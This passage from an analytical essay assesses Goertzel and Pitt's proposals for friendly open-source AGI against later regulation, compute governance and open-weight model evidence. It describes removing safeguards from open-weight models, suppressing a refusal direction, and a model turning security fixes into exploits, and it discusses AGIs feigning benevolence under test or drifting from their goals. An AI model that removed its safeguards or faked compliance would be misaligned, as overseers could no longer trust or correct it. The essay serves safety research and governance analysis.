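The European Union has clearer powers. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that wants to keep selling in that market has a strong reason to fix its model. But it could keep developing the model elsewhere, so the Commission can't use these powers to impose a general halt.

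Three bills in the US Congress, none of them law, would strengthen government control of frontier models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in December in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter *Transformer*. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force.

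Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of these three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs also promised emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

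Goertzel and Pitt considered legal limits on AI development very unlikely. The SAFE AI Act matters most for that forecast because it covers development as well as release. Officials could require a company to set and stay within limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to build them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Goertzel and Pitt may yet be right, since the draft has only one Republican backer and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. However, voters in a *Transformer* poll wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown.

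Lawmakers have also avoided the problem of telling AGI from narrow AI by defining the models they regulate without referring to AGI. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The American framework reportedly covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available.

These definitions are workable, but they match danger only loosely. As methods improve, developers can train a dangerous model with less computing power and stay under a fixed threshold. A relative threshold rises as the field advances, so a model that worried officials last year may fall below it this year. Governments can draw a usable line, contrary to what Goertzel and Pitt claimed, but the two were right that it would be hard to draw one around the dangerous systems.

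Their prediction about rivals has held up better. Stratfor, in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), warned that American limits on frontier models threatened to slow US innovation and hand Chinese companies a victory, essentially Goertzel and Pitt's argument. However, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November. That may be more than Goertzel and Pitt expected, but it doesn't commit either country to slow down.

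### Whether inspectors could enforce a halt

Goertzel and Pitt thought it would be next to impossible to monitor AGI development. They seem to have pictured AGI as software that a small team could write almost anywhere. Training a frontier model now takes a data center with at least tens of thousands of specialized chips and enough electricity to run them. They did not foresee this requirement, which is the main reason some people now think governments could enforce a halt.

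Turchin and colleagues made an early version of the argument in 2019. They suggested restricting a scarce resource that AI development needs, and the scarcest they found was chip factories, which cost billions of dollars and numbered around 200 worldwide. But they feared that enough computers to create AGI might already exist, and they thought a ban would be workable only under a powerful global government.

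Sastry, Heim and colleagues developed the case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Chips are physical, so authorities can detect them, count them and deny them to particular users, which is much harder with data or algorithms. The supply chain is also very concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips.

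Governments that find the chips also need to know what they are being used for, because a data center that runs chatbots for customers can also train new models. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would give a record of the whole training run to inspectors, who would check it against the snapshots by repeating small parts of the computation. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

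MIRI's draft treaty relies on similar methods. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 used. It would also monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Because better algorithms would make even small clusters dangerous, the treaty would also restrict some AI research.

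This is a good answer to the comparison with nuclear tests, at least for now. A country that wants to break the ban at the frontier has to obtain, house and power a huge number of chips, and other countries have a fair chance of noticing. But those countries would need to track chips better than anyone does today. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of the company's chips to China through the firm Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. If the allegation is true, a seller under existing export controls lost track of its own products. Supporters of a treaty can reply that inspectors would do better than a seller, which is plausible but untested on this scale.

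Progress in algorithms is a harder problem because it reduces the computing needed for a given ability, so inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. A ban on research is also much harder to police than a ban on data centers. An enforced halt therefore looks technically feasible for some years and more doubtful after that. Goertzel and Pitt's pessimism fits that later period fairly well.

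Delay also needs governments willing to enforce it. Turchin and colleagues thought that only a spectacular AI accident might win support for an agency with the power to shut laboratories by force. The task is smaller than they assumed, because chipmaking is so concentrated that the United States, China and a few chipmaking countries could do most of the enforcing. The United States and China would still each have to give up the chance of getting ahead, and better inspection helps only by assuring each that the other has stopped too.

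## Nine ways to make open-source AGI more likely to be friendly

Because they expected governments to fail at controlling AGI, Goertzel and Pitt concentrated on what its builders could do. Their 2012 paper makes nine suggestions, with OpenCog as the running example:

1. Give the AGI the capacity to acquire several kinds of ethical knowledge and combine them.
2. Teach it ethics through rich interaction, in stages that suit its development.
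3. Give it a stable, hierarchical goal system.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved.
5. Link it tightly to the global brain.
6. Help people with very different views reach a deep consensus.
7. Create a community of AGIs that support one another.
8. Advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together, at a measured pace.
9. Develop advanced AGI sooner, not later.

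Goertzel and Pitt admitted that nobody understood any of the nine ways particularly well, but they expected the combination to improve the odds of a friendly AGI. The global brain and the search for consensus would help supply the machine's values. The suggestions about memory, teaching and goals are hardly structural, since they try to give a single machine good values, as Friendly AI does. Unlike Friendly AI, they don't require a proof of success. Goertzel and Pitt also said little about what evidence would show success, which is a serious gap in a plan for improving the odds.

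### Six kinds of memory and a long education

Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI capable of the full range of human ethical understanding. They took six kinds of memory from psychology and paired each with an ethical ability and a way of teaching it.

| Kind of memory | Ethical ability | How a teacher reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic (past events) | Judging a situation by comparing it with earlier ones | Acting out real or imagined episodes |
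| Sensorimotor (perception and movement) | Feeling what others feel by mirroring their reactions | Making pictures or sounds that recreate an experience |
| Declarative (facts) | Reasoning about right and wrong | Explaining in language |
| Procedural (skills) | Doing right out of habit | Demonstrating actions to imitate |
| Attentional (what to notice) | Noticing when ethics matters | Pointing things out |
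| Intentional (goals) | Managing one's own goals, such as deciding when an end justifies the means | Telling the student what one is trying to do |

A machine that knows only rules may not recognise when a rule applies, and one that only imitates good behaviour may fail to act well in a new situation. A machine with all six abilities should make fewer mistakes of both kinds. OpenCog stores its knowledge in the AtomSpace, a weighted network of concepts. Programmers could enter ethical statements there directly, or the system could extract them from its record of past lessons. When it perceived that someone was upset, it would focus on that fact, and it could learn to expect similar reactions from people it had never met.

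Researchers could test this by comparing the full system with a version that has only explicit rules, in situations new to both. If the full system scored better, that would show it understood ethics better, but not that it cared about ethics. It could read people's feelings well and use that skill to deceive them, as a con artist does.

So a lot depends on how an AGI is taught. Goertzel and Pitt used a theory of ethical development that Goertzel had worked out with Stephan Bugaj. An AGI starts out pre-ethical, with no consistent regard for others, and moves to conventional ethics when it grasps the Golden Rule and the idea of law. Mature ethics requires it to combine reasoning about justice with empathy. An "enlightened" stage adds humility about its own moral intuitions. Lessons should match the stage, because an AGI that hasn't yet learned to share won't benefit from a lecture on the nature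 of justice.

The OpenCog team planned to have human players teach game characters in a shared virtual world. A character would start with a bias towards seeking its teacher's approval and would also see the teacher reward or scold others. Teachers would have to explain their verdicts and live by their own principles, since the AGI would otherwise see their actions contradict their words. After varied lessons in several game worlds and robot bodies, the AGI should be able to work out what the cases had in common and apply that elsewhere.

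Good behaviour in an unfamiliar world, with no teacher present and something to gain from cheating, would be decent evidence that the character's lessons had worked. Good behaviour in class would be much weaker evidence, because a machine that seeks approval has a reason to behave well whether or not it cares about anyone. But a machine clever enough to recognize a test could feign benevolence in the unfamiliar world too.

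Goertzel thought upbringing would matter a great deal. In the first part of his dialogue with Muehlhauser, he recalled a 2010 class in which Salamon argued that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly be unfriendly. Goertzel had answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted one with a roughly human-like architecture and friendly-looking goals, which people would raise with care and integrate into society. This answers the argument about random minds, but it leaves open how human-like a mind must be for a caring upbringing to work on it as it does on a child. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel conceded that he could fully defend only the claim that OpenCog "might turn out benevolent if raised properly".

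He couldn't try it at the time, because the team had implemented only about half of the OpenCog design. Its successor, described in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), still relies partly on "human education and supervision".

### What the machine should learn

Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation*, extended the programme by asking what ethics such a student should learn. He thought mainstream moral philosophy was a poor choice because its philosophers look for a principle that one judge can apply alone, and the leading principles contradict each other. A superintelligent student might well conclude that ethics is relative and that it has no reason to favour humans.

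Cox instead proposed teaching AGIs to negotiate. A Harvard student, asked whether a doctor should kill one healthy patient to save four others who each needed an organ, suggested taking organs from one of the four, who would die anyway. Cox liked this answer and wanted AGIs to look for similar ways out of dilemmas. He also wanted them to follow a "Rainbow Rule" of treating others as those others want to be treated, and to be wise, meaning that they should balance the full range of values rather than pursue a few very efficiently.

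An AGI trained in negotiation should look for arrangements that serve both itself and us. A good test would be whether it still bargains fairly with people who have nothing to offer and no way to resist. Cox acknowledged this difficulty, citing the Athenians in Thucydides, who negotiated with the much weaker Melians by demanding total surrender. Skill at negotiation doesn't make the stronger party want a fair deal, so the AGI also needs the right goals.

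### Stable goals at the top

Goertzel and Pitt took human memory as a model for AGI, but not human motivation. People drop goals, pursue conflicting ones and misjudge what they want, and those with unchecked power often abuse it. An AGI could instead have one or more explicit top goals set by its makers. It would derive subgoals from them, and a significant share of its activity would serve these goals. One top goal should be to understand the others better, including how they relate, so that the AGI can balance them when they conflict.

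Goertzel and Pitt suggested keeping the top goals stable by embedding them in a network of related concepts. If a goal disappeared, the concepts around it might still steer the machine in much the same direction. The design has worked if the stated goals predict what the machine does, and still do so after long learning and self-modification. They warned that other processes might override the explicit goals.

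In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel himself gave a reason to expect this. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so he doubted that any highly intelligent system could be driven by them alone, and he thought real systems might naturally drift from some goals towards others. He meant this as reassurance about machines with stupid goals, but drift could also take a machine away from friendly goals, unless something about those goals makes them last.

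OpenCog's goals in 2012 came from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's theory of motivation. They included demands for energy, for certainty (which encourages exploration) and for affiliation, meaning the company and attention of other agents. These goals were not particularly friendly. A demand for energy is close to the drive for self-protection that worried Omohundro, and a machine can seek the company of others without caring about their welfare. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that the goals were "not currently chosen specifically to promote friendliness". They were still studying how such demands interact, which is sensible with a game character, but it means that their main example didn't test their main claim.

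Goertzel later lost confidence in fixed goals. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he doubted that unchangeable components, guardrails or guardian AIs would work for AGI at or beyond the human level. He expected a system with both fixed and adaptable parts to use the adaptable parts to get around the fixed ones. Muehlhauser had made much the same argument to him in April 2012, saying that a superhuman AGI would find a way around hard-wired rules.

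Goertzel's replacement was the "metagoal", a goal about how the machine's other goals may change. One version uses the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the rule by which the machine revises itself, and let d measure the distance between two possible states, *x* and *y*. If

d(F(*x*), F(*y*)) ≤ c · d(*x*, *y*), with c < 1,

then every revision brings the two states closer together, and repeated revision leads to a single resting point. With c = 0.5, for example, states that start 8 units apart are at most 4 apart after one revision and 2 after the next. A machine with such a rule would eventually settle down. But the theorem doesn't say that it will settle on friendly goals. In this simple form, the resting point is also the same wherever the machine starts, so its makers must build their values into the revision rule as well as the initial goals. Goertzel only sketched his proofs and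 didn't expect an absolute guarantee.

The list of demands has improved more clearly. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) added nurturing and legitimacy to the needs of a conversational agent descended from the OpenCog design. Legitimacy covers ethical and safety limits. The agent tries to keep each need within an acceptable range, because an agent that maximized nurturing could become a "pathological caretaker". A strong objection to an action is supposed to work almost like a veto, but in the published formula it cancels only the contribution of the goal it belongs to, so a complete veto requires attaching the safety objection to every goal.

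This partly repairs the 2012 omission, at least in theory. Mikeda and Goertzel said that they had not described a complete implemented system, that values remained "underformalized", and that a system might learn to simulate compliance. They hoped people could catch a system doing this by auditing records of its internal states and actions.

### Slow self-improvement, in company

An AGI that can rewrite its own code could undo its education and its goals. Goertzel and Pitt therefore wanted it to rewrite itself in isolation as little as possible, and to have a strong built-in motivation to consult people and other AGIs about any changes. This is almost the opposite of "AI boxing", in which the builders cut the machine off from the world. Consultation slows self-modification and gives others a chance to object before a change takes effect. We could tell that it was working if people objected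 to an upgrade the machine wanted and the machine gave it up as a result.

The obvious weakness is that people may understand less of each proposed change as the machine gets smarter, so their approval means less. They may also have very little time to review it. Goertzel and Pitt said that self-improvement might hit bottlenecks nobody had noticed. But *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, which Goertzel co-wrote for a book on the Singularity, argues that the commonly suggested bottlenecks, including hardware, are unlikely to matter much. If that's right, self-improvement will be slow only if the machine is willing to wait for people.

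More recent work gives some support to the worry. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organization Forethought, concludes that once AI can fully automate AI research, software improvements could plausibly make progress faster and faster without new hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Forethought estimated a roughly 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. If these forecasts are right, people would have less than a third of the usual time to consider each advance, and a project that waited for them to do so would risk losing its lead to a close rival.

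### Whether an early start leaves more time for ethics

Goertzel and Pitt wanted AGI and ethical theory to advance together. At each new level of intelligence, researchers would study the systems they had, revise their ideas about ethics, and change the next design accordingly. This works only if builders sometimes change or delay a design because of the findings.

To encourage this, Cox drafted a modest US law that would require every federally funded AI project to state in advance how it might affect the friendliness and wisdom of future AI, and later report whether its prediction was right. Agencies would also spend at least 1 percent of their AI research funds on ethical and social questions. Cox modeled the law on environmental impact statements. It would have produced useful information, but it didn't cover privately funded work or require anyone to stop.

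Goertzel and Pitt's own answer, apart from the AI Nanny, was to build AGI sooner. They argued that because hardware, programming languages and algorithms keep improving, the same AGI ideas would take longer to turn into working systems in 2012 than ten years later. They saw no danger at that point of practical work outpacing ethics, so an early start would give ethicists more time to work alongside developing systems. They also expected exciting results to attract money, some of which would go to ethics.

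People at the Singularity Institute had considered a similar idea. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg summarized a talk he had given with Carl Shulman of the Institute, in which they argued that an early Singularity would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one.

The pessimists object that early work also brings AGI closer. Suppose a project begun in 2012 takes twenty years and one begun in 2027 takes ten. The early project gives ethicists twenty years with a developing system, and the late one gives them ten. But the early project produces AGI in 2032 instead of 2037, so they have five fewer years in total. Which matters more depends on how the ethical work gets done. If people can do most of it with pencil and paper, as the Institute hoped to do with its proofs, the total matters more and delay is better. If they need real systems to study, Goertzel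 and Pitt's case for starting early has some merit.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Goertzel and Pitt's paper called this part "a little shaky" and noted that Goertzel stood to benefit if people followed the advice. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, though it doesn't refute it. The user who posted the paper doubted that the whole approach would work after a hard takeoff or with a serious hardware overhang, in which plenty of spare computing power is already available when the right software is developed.

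The early start had to produce AGI while computers were still weak, but OpenCog had not done so by the time companies began training neural networks in huge data centers. Its developers later redesigned it from the ground up, partly so that it could scale. Goertzel and Pitt had warned that once computing power was plentiful, people relatively unconcerned with ethics could rush ahead by brute force. Whatever one thinks of the companies' ethics, the prediction about brute force was a good one, and the slow period that Goertzel and Pitt wanted to use is largely over.

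Their comparison still holds in a narrow sense, because AGI work will probably be faster in ten years than it is now. But the comparison favours starting immediately whenever tools are improving, however dangerous the current pace. It was persuasive in 2012 because of the further claim that ethics could easily keep up, which is much harder to believe today.

### Values that the next user can remove

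Anyone who copies an open-source AGI can delete its top goals, teach it different lessons, or remove its tendency to consult people. Goertzel and Pitt recognized that a malevolent group could fork an open project (copy it and develop it separately). They hoped that the concepts around a goal would make it hard to remove, and that habits of attention learned early would resist unethical replacements. These features may protect a system against accidents and careless changes, but someone with the full source code and enough time can replace the concepts and habits too. Explicit goals may even be the easiest to replace, because an attacker can find them using the same labels as an inspector.

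The best current evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Before release, developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described protections for open-weight models as immature and reported that people had already altered many models to perform harmful tasks or disable their safeguards. It also put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the problem affects capable systems too.

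Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive later training, so far with limited success. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six such defences in *A Few Steps Further*, and in every case the model ended up more harmful than at release. The defences mostly delayed the loss of protection, though one kept harmfulness low on one model. Some of the altered models lost general ability as they became more harmful.

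This is only indirect evidence about the AGI that Goertzel and Pitt had in mind. Values learned through a long education might be harder to remove than a habit of refusing requests, though nobody has shown that they would survive a determined attempt.

A more promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that this produces safeguards that resist tampering better. But it limits only what an altered model knows, and doesn't preserve the values the original was meant to have. It would also work less well for a general intelligence, which could learn almost anything, presumably including what its makers left out.

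The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users will never try to remove a safeguard, because they lack the skill or have no reason to. Built-in values could therefore guide most copies of an open AGI, but they would do little to stop the people most determined to misuse one.

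## Whether open development is safer than a secret project

Goertzel and Pitt thought open development, despite the risk of malicious copies, was probably safer than a top-secret installation staffed by a few exceptionally brilliant and morally upright people. They called this an intuition and didn't try to argue for it rigorously.

### Why the builders trusted the crowd

Goertzel and Pitt's case for open development began with scepticism about any self-appointed elite that claims to know what is best for everyone, even if its members are "genuine saints". They had more respect for collective intelligence, which an open project can draw on because anyone may contribute.

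Goertzel and Pitt also appealed to Linus's law, a maxim about open-source software named after Linux creator Linus Torvalds: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." If enough people read a program, someone will notice each error and someone will find it easy to fix. Goertzel and Pitt said that a closed project rarely gets criticism of this quality. Outside theorists can't find flaws in a design they have never seen, and programmers can make mistakes when implementing even a sound design.

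Finally, Goertzel and Pitt doubted that secrecy would work. Someone might subvert the leaders of a closed group, or outsiders might take its work by force. A member might defect for power or money, or after an internal quarrel. They thought nobody should take very seriously a group's claim to be immune to these risks.

That shows secrecy is unreliable, but not that it's worse than openness. If a secret project's code leaks after five years, dangerous people get it five years later than they would have from an open project. The argument from distrust is stronger, because it applies even to a group that keeps its secrets perfectly.

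Goertzel and Pitt observed that knowledge of many dangerous technologies is already public, yet the many terrorist groups that exist make little use of it. They thought the likely reason was that people who join such groups can seldom turn published science into working systems. They admitted that nobody could say how far this protection extends. A bigger problem is that an AGI would supply the skill these groups lack, so an open AGI could remove the barrier that had made other open knowledge fairly safe.

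### Hibbard's argument from corruption

Bill Hibbard's *Open Source AI* (2008) argues for open development. Hibbard was at least as worried about a small group using AI to rule everyone else as about AI turning on humanity. He compared AI designers to politicians and company directors, who act as agents for other people and may be tempted to serve themselves. Because superhuman AI will affect everyone, he argued, its designers and funders are humanity's agents whether or not they want to be, and the temptation will be intense. Transparency is the usual protection against corrupt agents, so Hibbard wanted law and public opinion to recognize this relationship and require open-source designs.

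Hibbard also argued for openness in response to Yudkowsky's hope for a proof of friendliness. Yudkowsky wanted to prove only that a machine's intentions would stay friendly, not what it would achieve. Hibbard answered that intentions are physical, so a proof about them is also a proof about the world. He argued that if friendliness can't be guaranteed, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws, and that even a proof would need to be published openly because proofs often contain mistakes.

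The claim about physical intentions is the weaker part, since engineers can prove a program correct assuming the hardware works and deal with hardware faults separately. But Hibbard was right that a proof needs outside checking, whether or not Yudkowsky's programme could succeed.

Critics of openness often cite nuclear and biological weapons, where secrecy has arguably helped. Hibbard thought the comparison misleading because those weapons only destroy. An elite that uses them loses productive capacity and legitimacy, while an elite that uses AI selfishly keeps both and becomes more powerful. This is his best argument against secrecy, because the prospect of gaining power is a motive for misuse that the keepers of nuclear secrets mostly lack.

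He argued that benign and competent people must build AI before malicious users do, and that their AIs must then stop the harmful ones. He expected progress to be gradual, perhaps with years or decades between human-level AI and an intelligence explosion, because minds need time to learn from the world. He thought democratic governments would win even a race based on an open design, because they have far more resources than anyone else. All of this depends on a slow takeoff, since in a fast one the first careless team to use the published design might leave nobody else time to react.

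Hibbard also cited his own experience of releasing Vis5D, a 3-D visualization system, as open source in 1989. The problems he had feared never appeared. He acknowledged that this was anecdotal. It's also weak evidence about AGI, since people can't do much harm with visualization software.

He returned to the subject with a petition. Hibbard's *The Reductionist Apocalypse* dates the petition, and an article that Goertzel and a few others co-wrote, to March 11, 2016. Both called for transparency about what AI is used for and how it works, including open-source code. Critics pointed to the essay "Should AI Be Open?", which warned that open code would help "Dr. Amoral" and "Dr. Evil" as well as "Dr. Good".

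Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good really was good. He gave the example of Volkswagen, which could misrepresent what its emissions software did because the code was a trade secret. He also predicted that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions have, so secret projects would be hard to hide and governments could find and stop them if the public demanded it.

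His prediction about computing has held up well, but the expense of computing only protects against people who would have to train a model themselves from published code. Someone who can download a finished model needs only enough hardware to run it.

### The Institute's preference for a careful project

The Singularity Institute once supported open development. It sponsored OpenCog under Goertzel, who became its director of research in early 2007. Even then, Hibbard found its politics puzzling. The Institute wanted strict constraints on AI design, and Hibbard couldn't see who but governments would enforce them, yet Yudkowsky had expressed contempt for politics. Hibbard asked whether the Institute meant to build a friendly AI that took control of the world before governments had time to react.

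Goertzel and Pitt didn't say why the Institute had come to prefer closed development, but Yudkowsky explained its strategy in October 2013, after it had become MIRI. He and Luke Muehlhauser met Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two Stanford researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic). MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements and an edited, partly paraphrased transcript.

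In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky says that civilization didn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own, so the mission was "just go do it". MIRI would bring together people who could work through the theoretical problems and find the money to pay them. He never had much hope of handing safety results to a random AGI project 30 years later, because a project had to build safety in from the ground up. The work could happen outside "MIRI's basement", but only in a project far more worried about the danger than any that existed.

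This is an argument for a careful project, which could still publish a good deal. Yudkowsky's next task, for example, was to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI, perhaps on Facebook. The argument for secrecy also needs the claim that if only an exceptionally careful team can build AGI safely, publishing how to build it mostly helps teams that can't do so safely.

Yudkowsky had a similar worry about science as a whole. Amodei recalled him saying that efforts to make science more honest might do harm by speeding up AI more than Friendly AI. Yudkowsky replied that this was harder to argue, but admitted to mixed feelings about news of academic growth.

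Yudkowsky also had less faith in outside reviewers than Goertzel and Pitt did. According to MIRI, he had observed that novices who tried to develop ideas about Friendly AI didn't seem to ask what could go wrong with them. On his view, one reader who looks for a fatal flaw is worth more than a thousand who don't. Karnofsky and Steinhardt thought his observation about novices had no bearing on whether academics could do the work, since established fields train people better.

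The programmer Wei Dai, who had argued against the Institute's plan since 2004, later gave the best reply. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Wei Dai, 2025) compares the plan with cryptography, where researchers publish "provably secure" systems with their proofs and everyone in the field has a reason to look for mistakes. Some of these systems still turn out years later to be insecure because the proof relied on a false assumption. Dai argued that a small team working quickly and in secret on a much harder problem couldn't justify enough confidence in its machine to switch it on. A cautious team would therefore never launch, which would make the plan pointless, and a team that launched anyway would be reckless.

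One commenter replied that every alternative was bad too and that a large democratic project would probably have made the same mistakes. Others disputed whether MIRI had ever planned to build the machine itself, but agreed that it later kept its research confidential by default for several years.

Wei Dai's argument seems right about checking safety work, but that doesn't mean a project should publish everything. A team could in principle publish its safety argument and withhold the methods that make its AI powerful. How well that would work depends on how far the two can be separated.

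### Open code, open science and open goals

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom considered how different kinds of openness affect two problems. The control problem is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control such an AI to use it for the common good.

He was most worried about open source code and open science. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can get close to the leader. That makes it harder for the leader to be careful. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A leader who is a year ahead can take that time, but one who is a month ahead would lose the lead. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe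 one.

The number of competitors matters too, because it takes only one to go ahead without safeguards. Suppose that each team independently has a 5 percent chance of being willing to do so. The chance that at least one of *n* teams is willing is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is about 14 percent for 3 teams and 79 percent for 30. Real teams influence one another, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show why Bostrom expected a large field to contain someone reckless. A large field would also find it harder to agree on restraint.

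The case for openness seems stronger on the political problem, because a small group is less likely to monopolize AI if everyone has the code. But Bostrom pointed out that this depends on what is in short supply. If hardware is scarce, open code favours whoever owns the computers, broadly existing governments and wealthy companies. If the only thing missing is one last idea, open code could help a tiny group. Closed development strongly favours big teams because each team must make every discovery itself, but with open code a "guy in a garage" can add the final piece to everyone else's work. Goertzel and Pitt wanted openness partly to keep AGI away from a small elite, but in this case it could give such an elite control of AGI.

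Bostrom was much more favourable to other kinds of openness:

- **Safety techniques.** Sharing these seemed unambiguously good to him, as long as it didn't reveal too much else. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, which they can test, so outside criticism should help safety more.
- **Goals and governance.** He generally welcomed openness here. Rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to cut corners.
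- **Capabilities.** The effects are mixed. Society gets more time to prepare, but news of a rival's progress may also speed up the race.

He also thought the timing mattered. If advanced AI is far off, publishing code today may do little harm, since the knowledge would have spread by then anyway. A project could start open and close later, but a project that keeps this option can't credibly promise to share its AGI, and that promise was one of the main reasons to want openness. Closing also affects only future work, because nobody can recall code or a model that thousands of people have already copied.

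Bostrom's analysis was tentative, but his distinctions between kinds of openness are more useful than a choice between open and closed. A project that published its goals and safety methods would satisfy many of the builders' demands without giving its rivals the technology. It would not satisfy Hibbard, because outsiders would still need to inspect the software. Volkswagen's software cheated on emissions tests, and a published environmental policy would not have revealed that.

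### How the claims of 2012 have fared

Enough capable models are now available for download to test some of these claims, though they are open in a different sense from the one Goertzel and Pitt had in mind. An open-source AGI project would have let outsiders follow the whole development process, whereas developers of open-weight models usually withhold the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can study such a model's internals and have most of the power to misuse it, but they can't fully check how its developers shaped it.

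Even this partial openness has helped safety research. Researchers could run the tests of tamper-resistant safeguards described in the previous section because they could retrain the models. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal of harmful requests depended on a single direction in each model's internal activity, which they could suppress to switch refusal off. Linus's law predicts discoveries like this, but it also depends on someone then fixing the bug. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version, but people who want the old one for harmful purposes will keep it.

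A published fix can even help attackers if it hasn't yet reached users. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could exploit this delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in a research test, the model turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This is evidence against the claim that dangerous groups lack the skill to use public knowledge, because the model supplied much of the skill.

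Open models have also been misused. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that offenders were making child sexual abuse images with image models they could run on their own computers. Criminals and spies use closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organizations. Because Anthropic ran the model itself, it could detect the campaign and ban the accounts. A developer can't do that when the model runs on someone else's machine. The record supports the pessimists on misuse, but it doesn't show that open models have caused more total harm than closed ones.

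Several researchers have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which bears on Bostrom's worry about the leader's margin. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general capability index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since the previous October. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured gaps of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo on December 3.

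Other measurements give a longer lag. Barry measured the lag in hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) gives four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The private benchmarks are probably a better guide to general ability, since developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally.

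On most of these measures, open models would catch up, or nearly catch up, with a leader who stopped for Bostrom's six months. But closed rivals would probably catch up first. In a September 2026 ranking that Mozilla reproduced, the top four models were all closed and the next four were open. Open-weight models would matter more if the leading companies agreed to pause together. On Epoch AI's figure, open developers would reach the level of the paused models in about four months, provided they could keep improving at the same pace without newer closed models to learn from. After that, the agreement would have to include them or end.

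Later events support Goertzel and Pitt's claim that closed groups leak. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from employees' discussions, according to *The New York Times*. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure while secretly working with Chinese companies. Both cases are fairly close to the raids and betrayals that Goertzel and Pitt predicted. Limited sharing can fail too. Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly.

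In the OpenAI and Google cases, however, the thieves are not known to have taken a finished model. Closed laboratories have kept a lead of several months despite the leaks, so secrecy does seem to give them some time. It's less clear that they use that time for safety, as the pessimists' argument requires. Goertzel and Pitt's distrust of elites is harder to test, since it concerns what a group would do with far more power than any laboratory has yet had. OpenAI's later retreat from openness at least shows that a developer can withdraw a promise to share when the technology becomes valuable.

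## Sousveillance and open inspection of AGI projects

Sousveillance, or watching from below, might let outsiders monitor an AGI company even if it stops publishing its code. If this worked, people could catch a dangerous project early. The AI Nanny, by contrast, would monitor everyone without any outside oversight.

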